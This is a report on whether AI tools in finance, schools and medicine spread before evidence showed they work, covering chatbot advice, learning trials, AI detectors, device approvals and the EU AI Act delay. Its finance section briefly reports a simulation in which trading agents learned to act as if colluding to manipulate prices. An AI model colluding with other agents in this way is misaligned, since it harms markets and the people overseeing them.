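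The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, describes AI as tying the financial system together through "common technologies and providers". It adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control single agents and groups of them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the Bank's concern that agents in different institutions reacting to similar information could make price swings larger and cash scarcer in a crisis.

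Agents may also cause trouble without sharing a supplier. In a simulation by researchers at the Wharton business school, trading programs that never communicated learned from one another's responses to behave as if they had agreed to manipulate prices. A simulation can't show how often this would happen in real markets, where people are still mostly in charge of trades. But the result means that testing each program alone could miss the problem.

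### Can people trust a chatbot with their money?

Advice has the least evidence and the weakest rules of any use of AI in finance. A British firm that gives personal investment advice needs the FCA's permission, and its customers can take a complaint to an ombudsman. Somebody who follows a tip from a general chatbot usually has neither protection.

In November 2025 the British consumer group Which? published a test of six AI tools on 40 everyday questions, including many about money and consumer rights. The best scored 71% and the worst 55%. One question deliberately misstated a tax rule, asking how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a tax-free savings account, when the real limit is £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot didn't notice and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Magesh and colleagues worried about this weakness in legal chatbots too.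 Newer models may well do better, but their scores would still measure only accuracy on test questions, not whether people who use chatbots end up with more money.

American regulators have punished companies more for their claims about AI than for the quality of AI advice. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for false statements about their use of AI. Delphia had told clients that it used their data to predict which companies would succeed, but it could not do this.

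In an earlier case, the product did act on customers' money. Hello Digit's app used an algorithm to move spare cash from people's current accounts into savings, and the company promised this would never cause an overdraft. It often did, and customers paid the fees. In August 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered the company to compensate them and pay a $2.7 million fine. If the company had covered every overdraft fee from the start, as it had promised, it would have had a good reason to fix the algorithm.

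Britain is still deciding how to regulate AI in finance. The FCA published a review of AI in consumer finance in July 2026, after members of Parliament had criticised regulators (Computer Weekly, *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review*, 2026). The FCA now plans rules on who is accountable when an AI agent acts for a customer and how much authority the customer can give it (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026).

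### The four facts for finance

No public source breaks down financial firms' AI spending by use, so the market size column has the weakest evidence here. In the PYMNTS survey, 85% of financial firms expected to raise their AI budgets within a year.

| Use | Market size | Uptake | Best evidence | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-office work | No reliable total | 65% of about 20 large US firms for recording revenue | Firms' own measurements, mostly unpublished | Mostly the firm |
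| Fraud detection | No reliable total | About a third of British firms in 2024 | Performance in live use | The bank for missed fraud; customers for blocked payments |
| Credit decisions | No reliable total | 16% of British firms in 2024; 60% of about 20 large US firms | Back-tests and live performance, but only for accepted borrowers | Lenders for bad loans; applicants for wrong refusals |
| Trading | No reliable total | 11% of British firms in 2024; few let AI decide alone | Daily profit and loss | Mostly the firm, unless many firms fail together |
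| Advice to consumers | Hard to separate from general subscriptions | No reliable count | Accuracy on test questions | Almost entirely users |

By the definition used here, consumer advice is the clearest case of premature deployment in finance. The evidence for credit scoring is much better, although it is thinnest for people lenders turn away. AI agents are harder to judge. They are widespread in British finance, and firms know little about the systems they run on, but most of their mistakes should still be reversible as long as almost nobody lets them act alone.

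## Did AI reach schools before anyone knew whether it helps learning?

Students began using AI before anyone knew whether it helped them learn. By early 2024, just over half of British undergraduates had used generative AI to help with assessed work. The best-known field experiment on whether chatbots help students learn came out that July.

Education is an awkward case for the theory that AI deployment follows money. Schools have tight budgets and buy slowly, yet education businesses report using AI about as often as financial firms do. Students could also use free chatbots without waiting for their schools to buy one.

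### Students' own use

About 84% of American high school students used generative AI for homework in 2025, according to the College Board, which runs the SAT entrance exam (Brief AI, *College Board*, 2026). A newer survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media put the figure at 70% of 13- to 17-year-olds (O'Neill, *70% of teens admit to using AI for schoolwork*, 2026). In that survey, 63% said they used AI to get answers and 35% to fix or improve an answer they already had.

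Use is even higher at British universities. For *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) polled 1,054 undergraduates in December 2025 and found that 94% had used generative AI for assessed work. Most had asked it to explain concepts, but 12% had put its text straight into their work, up from 3% two years earlier. Kortext, which sells AI study software, sponsored the survey.

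Many of these students had little help. In OpenAI research published in November 2026, 79% of students had used AI for homework but only 47% had been shown how, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI finds gap between students' AI use and school guidance* (2026). OpenAI sells to schools and did not give the sample size, but a Dartmouth survey of 1,003 American college students (2026) also found that they were mostly self-taught.

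### What schools buy and what they get free

Schools and universities have moved more slowly than their students. In the British survey, 38% of undergraduates said their university provided AI tools, up from 9% in 2024. Advance HE, a charity that works with universities, notes that ChatGPT was by far the most common, followed by Microsoft Copilot. In the autumn of 2024, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found teacher training in AI in 67% of low-poverty American school districts and 39% of high-poverty ones.

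Some of these tools cost schools little or nothing. In April 2025, just before final exams, OpenAI gave American and Canadian college students two free months of ChatGPT Plus, which normally cost $20 a month. That November it offered American schoolteachers a free version until June 2027. California State University agreed in 2025 to pay about $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT for more than 500,000 students and staff, which is less than $2 per person per month.

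A free offer can still be profitable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a free year costs a company $10 a student, and that one student in 20 later pays $240 a year for three years. The company spends $10 per student to earn an average of $36. A school's budget may therefore be a poor guide to how much sellers expect to earn from its students.

### The Los Angeles chatbot

Los Angeles, the second-largest school district in the United States, paid for its own chatbot. In March 2024 it unveiled "Ed", which was meant to answer students' and parents' questions about grades and coming tests. The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said it would "accelerate learning at a level never seen before" (Education Week, 2024). The tool was new, so he had no results to support this. The rollout was to begin with the 100 lowest-performing schools, according to LA School Report, and their students had the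 most to lose if the tool didn't work.

The contract with the developer, a start-up called AllHere, was worth up to $6 million over five years, or at most $3 a year for each of the district's about 400,000 students.

About three months after the launch, AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, left and the company furloughed most of its staff. A whistleblower also raised concerns about how the company handled student data. The district had paid $3 million when it switched Ed off. AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024, and two months later federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with defrauding investors. The charges do not concern whether the chatbot worked. She has pleaded not guilty, according to Education Week (2026).

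The FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in February 2026, and he resigned in June. *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) reports that he denied wrongdoing and that prosecutors had not charged him.

Ed probably did little lasting harm to students, since it ran for only a few months and the district could turn it off. Students' own use is much harder to stop. In September 2026 the district began blocking all generative AI on the laptops and tablets it gives students (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (LA Local, 2026) links the decision to a new policy on screen time. The block does not cover students' phones or home computers. Acemoglu and Lensman used secondary schools as an example of irreversible adoption for roughly this reason.

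### The Turkish experiment

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand maths students at a Turkish high school. Students practised problems in class and then took an exam without AI in the same 90-minute session. One group practised without AI. Another used "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would give answers. The third used "GPT Tutor", which also ran on GPT-4 but was instructed to give teacher-designed hints instead of answers.

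| Group | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Practice grades, a process measure, pointed in the wrong direction for one tool and greatly exaggerated the benefit of the other, so a school that tracked only those grades would have thought both tools were a great success. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education* gives the researchers' explanation that students with the plain chatbot let it solve the problems and did not learn the mathematics well enough to do it without help.

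GPT Tutor's safeguards largely removed the harm but did not make students better at maths than those who practised without AI. The experiment covered only four sessions, so a longer trial might have found a benefit.

### Trials in which students learned more

The World Bank tested free AI software in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, invited first-year senior secondary students to an after-school English programme and randomly chose participants from those interested. Over six weeks in 2024, pairs of students shared a computer and worked with Microsoft Copilot in up to twelve 90-minute sessions. Teachers supplied opening prompts that told Copilot to act as a tutor, then walked around the room to keep students on task.

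Participants' English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the ordinary end-of-year school exam. But the programme gave them up to 18 extra hours of supervised English, and no group in the trial got those hours without the chatbot, so some of the gain might have come from the extra time and the teachers.

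A trial at Middlebury College in Vermont kept study time nearly equal between students with and without AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Half could use ordinary ChatGPT. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, that half scored 0.28 standard deviations higher. A week later, they were still 0.21 ahead.

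The largest trial measured learning over whole terms. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, such as coaching programs and simulated clients. They randomly chose which classes got the tools immediately and which waited a term. The study covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Exam scores, mainly from supervised tests on paper, rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes and by 0.32 when they compared students.

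The uncertainty range for the class-level figure is 0.02 to 0.51, so the true gain could be anywhere from negligible to very large. The instructors had agreed to take part, and they may be keener or better at this than most. Students in the other classes could presumably still use a chatbot at home, so the trial shows the benefit of adding a well-designed tool but not whether students' own chatbot use helps.

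AI may even match a human tutor. *StudentBench* (2026) found that the two produced equivalent gains for students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. However, it counted any difference under 0.25 standard deviations as equivalent, and that margin is about as large as the whole benefit in the trials above.

Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 experiments. That is good for education research, where the median effect of a tested programme is about 0.10. But most of the experiments were short, and many used tools that researchers had adapted for teaching.

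### What happened to homework in one Chinese county?

The strongest evidence of harm comes from students who chose their own chatbots and used them without supervision. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) studied 26,811 secondary students in a county in central China, where reported AI use rose from almost nothing in 2022 to about 80% in June 2025. They compared the change in each student's results after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among students who never used it.

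After six months of AI use, homework scores were 18% higher and time per assignment had dropped from 64 minutes to 45. Scores in monthly exams without AI were 20% lower. Scores in high school and college entrance exams were 24% and 18% lower, but these losses took about two years to reach their full size.

The researchers did not assign AI at random. A teenager who is losing interest in school might start using a chatbot and also do worse in exams, and the worse results would be mistaken for an effect of the chatbot. Students also reported their own start dates in a survey at the end of the period, although their teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps.

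The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. A drop of 20% equals 1.4 standard deviations of students' average scores. Within a single subject, it is about half that, which is still several times larger than most effects in education. The pattern within the data is more convincing. About 81% of AI users finished homework faster than the fastest students without AI, scored well on it and did badly in exams. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI got similar exam results.

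### Why do the results differ so much?

AI can help students learn more per minute, but it also tempts them to study for less time. In the Chinese data, a student who cut homework from 64 minutes to 45 would have to learn 42% more per minute to learn as much as before. At Middlebury, AI increased what students learned in a fixed-length session by about a quarter. If that held for Chinese homework, students would learn as much in 45 minutes with AI as in about 57 minutes without it, which is still less than they would learn in 64. Even that estimate is generous, because many of them were probably copying.

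Supervision seems to reduce the copying. Contractor and Reyes's students worked with proctors in the room and were paid according to their performance. Their ChatGPT conversations showed that only 9% of those who used it had simply made it do the work. At home, four in five of the Chinese AI users appear to have done so. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys in which 46% of science and engineering students used AI as a shortcut to answers.

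The Middlebury students who had delegated their essays got much better marks for them than students without AI. A week later, when everyone wrote without help, that advantage had gone. Very few students delegated, and they had chosen to, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own.

Experiments that randomly assign how learners use AI are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six in which researchers steered some learners towards using a tool as a tutor. Later test scores rose in four of them, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, neither a specially built tutor nor written advice made a clear difference to what students knew. Good design often helps, but telling students to use AI wisely may not be enough.

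| Study | Tool | Supervision | Results without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Plain chatbot | In class, but free to ask for answers | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | Chatbot that gives hints | In class | About the same |
| De Simone and colleagues | Free Copilot with tutoring prompts | Teachers in the room | 0.23 SD higher in English |
| Contractor and Reyes | Ordinary ChatGPT | Proctors, with a time limit | 0.21 SD higher a week later |
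| Li and colleagues | Tools designed by instructors | Varied by course | 0.26 SD higher |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Any chatbot | Usually none | 20% lower after six months |

(SD stands for standard deviations.)

Better models may not help students learn more. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that pools earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between ChatGPT versions 3.5 and 4. The systems of late 2026 are far more capable than either, so they can explain more clearly, but they can also do a student's homework with fewer mistakes.

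Microsoft, which sells Copilot, acknowledges in its 2025 research review, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*, that general-purpose chatbots can damage critical thinking when students use them without teaching safeguards.

### Why does the harm appear late?

Homework usually gives a teacher the first sign that a student is struggling, and AI removes that sign by improving the homework. Teachers in the Chinese county would have seen better homework marks for months while students learned less. The OECD's *Generative AI Use by Students Causes Significant Decline in Academic Performance* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, recorded these losses in August 2026, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

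Students may not notice whether AI is helping them learn, either. Stephenson and Armstrong describe a study in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients with different kinds of help. Those who had AI but no feedback from lecturers scored lowest and were the most confident.

Connecting AI use to results is also hard. Schools hold the exam scores, while technology companies hold the records of what students asked at home. *The 50 percent problem*, an essay on the Chinese study, points out that researchers can rarely link the two sets of data. If scores fall across a country, the cause could also be the pandemic, phones or a change in the exam.

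Exams that rank students can completely hide a shared loss of learning. If nearly everyone in a year group learns less, colleges still fill the same places with mostly the same people. Each student loses little ground to classmates and so sees only a small part of the harm, but society ends up with less capable nurses and engineers.

Companies that make chatbots face almost no consequences if their products harm learning. A student who failed algebra after two years of using a free app would struggle to prove that the app was responsible. Since the 1970s, American courts have generally refused to hear "educational malpractice" claims even against schools, partly because so many things affect what a child learns.

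### Detectors and false accusations

Many universities responded to chatbots with detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Early detectors relied heavily on how predictable the words were, because language models tend to choose likely ones. People writing in a second language also often use common words and simple sentences. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English proficiency test, and on average the detectors classed 61% as AI-written.

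OpenAI withdrew its detector that July because of its low accuracy. It had caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. In August, Vanderbilt University switched off the detector sold by Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company. Turnitin claimed a false alarm rate of 1%, but Vanderbilt calculated that this would still have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers a year.

Newer detectors are much better. The one Contractor and Reyes used flagged 86% of the text from students who had ChatGPT write their essays. It also flagged 6.6% of the text from students forbidden to use AI. Some of those students may have broken the rules, but Contractor and Reyes think some of the flags were probably false alarms.

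A small false alarm rate still matters when most students are honest. Suppose that 1,200 of 10,000 essays contain AI text and a detector catches 85% of them, or 1,020. If it also flags 1% of the honest essays, 88 innocent students come under suspicion, about one in 13 of all those flagged. At 5%, the number rises to 440, or three in ten. A plagiarism checker can show the original source, but a detector gives only a score, so an innocent student has little evidence to dispute.

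In the British survey, 42% of undergraduates said fear of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI, down from 53% a year earlier. Some students who never used it for their essays said they worried constantly or avoided certain words. Supervised exams remove the need for an AI detector, and Princeton's faculty voted in May 2026 to have a proctor at every in-person exam. In the British survey, 65% of students said assessment had changed a lot because of AI.

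### The four facts for education

| Product | Market size | Uptake | Best evidence | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots students choose themselves | Hard to separate from general subscriptions; many use free versions | 84% of US high school students in 2025; 94% of UK undergraduates for assessed work | Controlled trials on tests without AI, with mixed results | Students, and later society |
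| Tools that schools and universities provide | No reliable total; at most $3 a student a year for Ed | 38% of UK undergraduates say their university provides one | Controlled trials on supervised exams, with gains for tools that instructors designed | Students; schools lose the money if a product fails |
| AI-writing detectors | No reliable total | No reliable count | Accuracy on past data | Students wrongly accused |

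Students' own use of AI was premature by the definition used here, because it became widespread before anyone had tested its effects, and lost years of learning are hard to recover. There is now better evidence for tools that teachers design and supervise than for most AI in law or medicine. Universities that punished students based only on an AI detector's score also acted too early, since a wrong accusation can lead to someone losing a degree.

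## Does market size explain the differences between the sectors?

Market size helps explain why companies built so many AI tools for doctors and lawyers. It is much less helpful in explaining where AI was deployed furthest ahead of the evidence, because the people in those cases mostly paid little or nothing.

| Sector | Market size | Uptake | Best evidence | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
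| Medicine | About $1.4 billion in the US in 2025 | 25% of US health care firms; over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health | Controlled trial on the outcome that matters, for very few products | Mostly patients |
| Law | No reliable total; Thomson Reuters paid $650 million for one maker | Most legal professionals in a 2026 industry report | Controlled trials on process measures | Clients, lawyers who sign the work, and people without lawyers |
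| Finance | No reliable total | 36% of US firms | Back-tests and performance in live use | Firms for trading and bookkeeping; customers for credit and advice |
| Education | No reliable total; at most $3 a student a year for the Los Angeles chatbot | 84% of US high school students; 94% of British undergraduates for assessed work | Controlled trials on supervised exams | Students |

Only medicine has even a rough revenue figure, so nobody can rank the sectors properly by market size. Health care is not well ahead of the other sectors in premature deployment, though its total spending suggests it should be.

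The theory better explains the tools that professionals pay for. AI scribes attracted many vendors and spread through hospitals before anyone had measured their effect on patients, and the two big legal publishers launched rival research tools within months of each other without clear evidence. Both cases look like the race that the economic models describe.

Market size does not explain the use of chatbots for homework, which students took up faster than any bank or hospital did, although schools spend very little on AI. It also does not explain their use for questions about a symptom, an eviction or a savings account. By the definition used here, these are among the clearest cases of premature deployment, yet none is a large market for a specialist seller.

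### How well does the work suit AI?

If AI spreads fastest where the work suits it, sectors that deal mostly in text should lead, as they do in the Census ranking. Medical devices allow a test of this idea outside the United States. According to *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, radiology accounts for 76.5% of the AI devices on the American list and 60.8% on the Australian list. *Approval of AI-Based Medical Devices in China From 2020 to 2025* reports 68.8% for China. The three countries have different rules and pay different prices, but a scan is a digital image in all of them, so technical fit is probably the main reason companies build so much for radiology.

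A large market doesn't guarantee that anyone uses the AI built for it. Diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes, suits AI very well. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any specialty to make a diagnosis without a doctor. In a trial of 900 patients it caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Yet fewer than 5% of diabetic patients in an American study had AI screening between 2019 and 2023, as *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* reports. In a survey of Swiss eye doctors described in *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology*, 92.9% were willing to use AI for this disease but 5.1% did.

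Fit also says little about evidence. A company can skip the trial just as easily when its product happens to be good.

### Do entry requirements hold AI back?

Note-writing and diagnosis make a useful comparison because hospitals buy AI tools for both. Clinicians at the Cleveland Clinic used an AI scribe in 3.5 million visits in just over a year. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 16 million American adults, private insurers paid for AI diagnostic software 14,133 times in six years, for about one adult in 1,900. The data exclude software inside scanners and tools that hospitals buy from their own budgets, so the true figure is higher, but it would have to be far higher to match the scribe's.

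Scribes usually go on sale without FDA review, while diagnostic software usually needs it, so the review requirement could explain why scribes spread faster. Other possible explanations are that scribes have a large market, that they work with language, and that a doctor can correct a draft before it hurts anyone. All of these explanations predict that scribes would spread faster, so the fact that they did is not evidence for one over the others.

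If entry requirements worked as intended, diagnostic software should have much better evidence than scribes. A few products do, such as the Swedish mammography software, but the evidence is generally poor. Only 2.5% of AI devices had a link to a registered trial, and in the sample behind *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026), 94% had reached the market by resembling an older product. Trials in ordinary clinics give mixed results. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* describes a trial in which AI reading of electrocardiograms raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1%. In another, an automatic flag for dementia, used alone, did not increase diagnoses. The American requirement seems to slow products down without producing much evidence of whether they help.

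Finance gives a different result. Regulators expected banks to validate credit models and mostly left bookkeeping tools alone, yet about as many firms in the small American survey used AI to assess credit risk as to record revenue. The British figure for credit was far lower, but there is no British figure for bookkeeping to compare it with. So validation may have improved the evidence on credit models without holding back their use much, at least in large American firms. One plausible reason is that validating a credit model costs less than validating a diagnostic tool. A bank already has the repayment records it needs for a back-test, whereas the maker of a diagnostic tool has to recruit patients and wait for results.

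### Who pays for errors, and who gets paid?

We would expect firms to be slowest to adopt AI where a mistake costs them most. Trading fits this well, but credit fits less neatly. Lenders lose so little by wrongly refusing a loan that they should have adopted AI quickly, yet only one British firm in six had. Bookkeeping shows that the size of the damage matters as well as who bears it, since firms pay for nearly all their own bookkeeping errors and still use AI there freely.

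The maker of the eye-screening product accepts contractual liability in place of the doctor, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. Doctors therefore risk little by using the product, but most still don't use it. Liability may have encouraged the maker to run a proper trial, but so did the FDA, which authorised the product through its stricter De Novo route.

The effect of such tools on doctors' incomes may better explain their slow spread. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) models doctors who earn a fee for each scan they interpret. As an invented example, suppose a radiologist makes a $20 profit on each report. Software that does the measuring saves $10 worth of time, so the radiologist is $10 better off. If the software improves until it can write the whole report unaided, the radiologist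 loses the $20. Even one who owns the AI service and keeps the $10 saving is $10 worse off than with no software.

In the model, doctors therefore support AI while it is mediocre and oppose it once it is good. If they influence what insurers cover, patients lose more from the resistance as the technology improves. Fooken and colleagues note that American radiologists' organisations told the FDA in 2020 that they backed AI that assists doctors and opposed AI that reads scans without a doctor's confirmation. They gave another reason, that performance varies between sites, and we can't tell from the model which reason mattered more. But the model gives some reason to think that a large market for assistive tools can exist alongside a small one for autonomous tools that have better evidence.

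### What if nobody has to buy it?

The availability of free general-purpose chatbots explains the worst gaps better than anything else. Far more British undergraduates use AI for assessed work than get an AI tool from their university. The evidence is also weak for people who ask a chatbot about their health, a court case or their savings.

Most of the checks on premature deployment described so far depend on a buyer, or on a seller that declares what its product is for. Banks have validators, hospitals have purchasing committees, and the FDA considers what a maker intends its product to do. Nobody is in a position to ask for evidence when a teenager opens a free app at home.

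There are two problems with treating this as a rival explanation to market size. First, the same few chatbots turn up in all four sectors, so this is closer to one observation than four. Second, free chatbots are a commercial product. A company that sells one assistant for every purpose can earn its money from programmers and office workers while millions of other people use the same assistant to ask about chest pain. The relevant market is then the one for assistants as a whole, which would predict early high-stakes use even in sectors with no money, as happened in schools.

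This explanation doesn't account for products that institutions chose. Hospitals installed the Epic sepsis model based on the maker's own figures, universities paid for AI detectors, and the largest law firms bought research tools based on a promise. Market size combined with the lack of an entry requirement explains those choices better.

### Can commercial pressure weaken the requirements themselves?

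An entry requirement looks like an independent explanation only if the industry can't change it. The European Union has provided a test with its AI Act of 2024, which puts duties on companies that provide AI for "high-risk" uses, on matters such as accuracy, bias and risk management. Leaseurope, a leasing industry body, notes that these uses include judging whether a person is creditworthy, and Cobalt, a law firm, also mentions recruitment, education, law enforcement and border control. The education entry covers how institutions treat students, such as in admissions or marking. It doesn't cover students who use chatbots for homework, so the list would have missed the largest gap in education even if it had applied on time.

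The duties for listed uses were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but in July the EU delayed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. It also delayed the date for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2, 2028.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives three official reasons. Technical standards were late, national authorities were not ready, and going ahead would have raised costs too much. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards can presume that they comply with the law. The Commission asked for the high-risk standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline kept by its research service. The first standard, which covers quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

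In July 2025, 46 executives from companies including Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz also called for a two-year pause in the EU's AI rules, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported at the time that the Commission was unwilling. Four months later, the Commission proposed starting the duties once the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for listed uses.

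Bankers thought this too vague. AFME's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) called a fixed delay the "highest priority" for banks in the capital markets, and the German Banking Industry Committee's *Comments on the European Commission’s proposal from 19 November 2025* (2026) described six months' notice as practically impossible for lenders. ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, wanted even longer.

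| Who asked | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 46 executives | Two-year pause on high-risk duties and on those for general-purpose models | 16 months for listed high-risk uses; general-purpose duties had already started in August 2025 |
| AFME | Fixed date of December 2, 2027, and more time if standards were still late | The date, with no automatic extension |
| German Banking Industry Committee | Fixed date from December 2027 for all high-risk AI | The date for listed uses; August 2028 for products |
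| ABBL | August 2028 for listed uses | December 2027 |
| Civil society groups | No delay | Refused |

The critics attribute the change to lobbying. Liberties, a civil rights group, blames technology companies and the American, Danish and German governments. ECNL, which works on non-profit law, calls the delay the most consequential part of the change and objects that it came without a proper impact assessment. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) matches the Commission's wider package of digital proposals to companies' position papers, and reports that the digital industry's yearly lobbying budget grew from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. Amnesty International's *EU*, a joint statement, warns that the deal "emboldens industry lobbying". By contrast, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*,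 argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only delayed the requirements without fixing them.

Both accounts can be true, since the standards were late and companies did press for the delay and get much of what they wanted. A matching position paper shows that a lobbyist asked for something, but not that the request caused it. Credit and education received the same 16-month delay, even though the lobbying described above came from banks and large companies, not schools, so there is little support for the idea that the richest markets win the most relief. The European AI Forum's reaction is weak evidence for either account. The trade association welcomed the proposal as the answer to a long-standing demand, but an association will claim success whoever made the decision.

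Products could come out earlier because a company that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the start date can keep selling that design with no new duties until it makes a significant change. A lender's supplier with a nearly finished product has a good reason to launch in November 2027 instead of January 2028. Frequent updates should limit this advantage, although the German bankers complained that the original proposal was unclear about what counts as a significant change.

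Commercial pressure can also make requirements stricter. In the model by Fooken and colleagues, doctors who influence the rules get the insurer to demand more paid reviews of AI output than patients would choose to buy. A rule that a human must check everything may therefore protect either patients or doctors' review fees.

### Why can't four sectors settle the question?

With four sectors and five candidate explanations, including market size, some weighting of the explanations will fit the cases perfectly whether or not it is right. The explanations are also correlated. Lawyers work with text, earn high fees and face no entry requirement for their software, so the legal sector supports all three explanations.

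Comparing countries gives only limited evidence about the effect of market size. The American list has 1,357 AI devices and the Australian list has 125, which roughly matches the difference in population, since the United States has about 12 times as many people. But China, with four times the American population, approved 154 devices in six years, while Golshani and Joseph found that the FDA authorised an average of 264 a year between 2023 and 2025. Prices, rules and definitions of an AI device also differ between the three countries.

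Disease burden worked as a test for drugs, but it runs into a similar difficulty with AI devices. In China the most common targets for these devices are the lungs, at 17.5%, then the heart and blood vessels, and then the head. Those are the sites of the country's biggest killers, but they are also the parts of the body that hospitals scan most, which gives developers plenty of images to train on. To separate the two explanations, a study would need to find diseases whose burden changed for reasons unconnected with the supply of images. *The Regulation of Medical AI* (Stern, 2022) describes where American AI devices come from and how often they fail, and discusses incentives, but nobody seems to have done for AI devices what Acemoglu and Linn did for drugs.

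### What happened when Medicare began to pay?

A change in payment is more promising, because it can suddenly enlarge a market while the technology and the safety rules stay the same. Medicare inadvertently created such a case with an earlier generation of AI. In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. According to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, adoption was below 5% at first. Medicare started paying extra for it in 2001. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* reports that by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, at a cost of more than $400 million a year.

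Large studies in ordinary clinics later found no gain in accuracy. One published in 2011 found that clinics using the software called more women back for further tests without catching more cancers, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. However, a British trial found that one reader with the software did about as well as two readers without it.

This is the strongest single piece of evidence that money can spread a medical AI product before anyone knows whether it works. However, there was no comparison group without Medicare payment, and other changes may have contributed to the spread: demand for screening was growing, radiologists were scarce and clinics were moving from film to digital images. The evidence also supports only half of the theory. The software had been on sale for about three years when Medicare began paying for it, so the larger market gave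 a weak product more users but cannot have hurried its release.

Eye screening shows the opposite pattern. Autonomous AI screening received its own billing code in 2021, but the share of diabetic patients screened by AI stayed under 5%. The price may be too low. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* gives a price of $45.75 per screening, so a clinic that screens 200 patients a year would take in $9,150 before paying for the camera, software and staff time.

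Zhang and colleagues found that paid uses of AI software under private insurance grew from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023. Three-quarters of these were for one type of product, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan. The researchers stress that their study is descriptive and cannot explain the growth. A national program that paid for the same kind of tool has produced data on patient outcomes. *Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes* found fewer deaths after the tool became available, though the patients before and after differed slightly and other care may have improved.

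People disagree about how much payment matters. AdvaMed (2026), the American device makers' association, argues that adoption depends on stable Medicare payment, which its members would receive. An opinion piece in City Journal counters that AI innovation does not appear to be waiting for it. The two may be talking about different things, adoption and development. According to A Health Podyssey, a health policy podcast, Medicare pays separately for about a dozen of the more than 1,300 authorised AI applications. Companies evidently develop devices and get them cleared without a promise of payment, but this does not show that hospitals use them. Even a billing code does not guarantee payment. Medicare paid only about a third of claims for one class of radiology software, according to AuntMinnie's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*.

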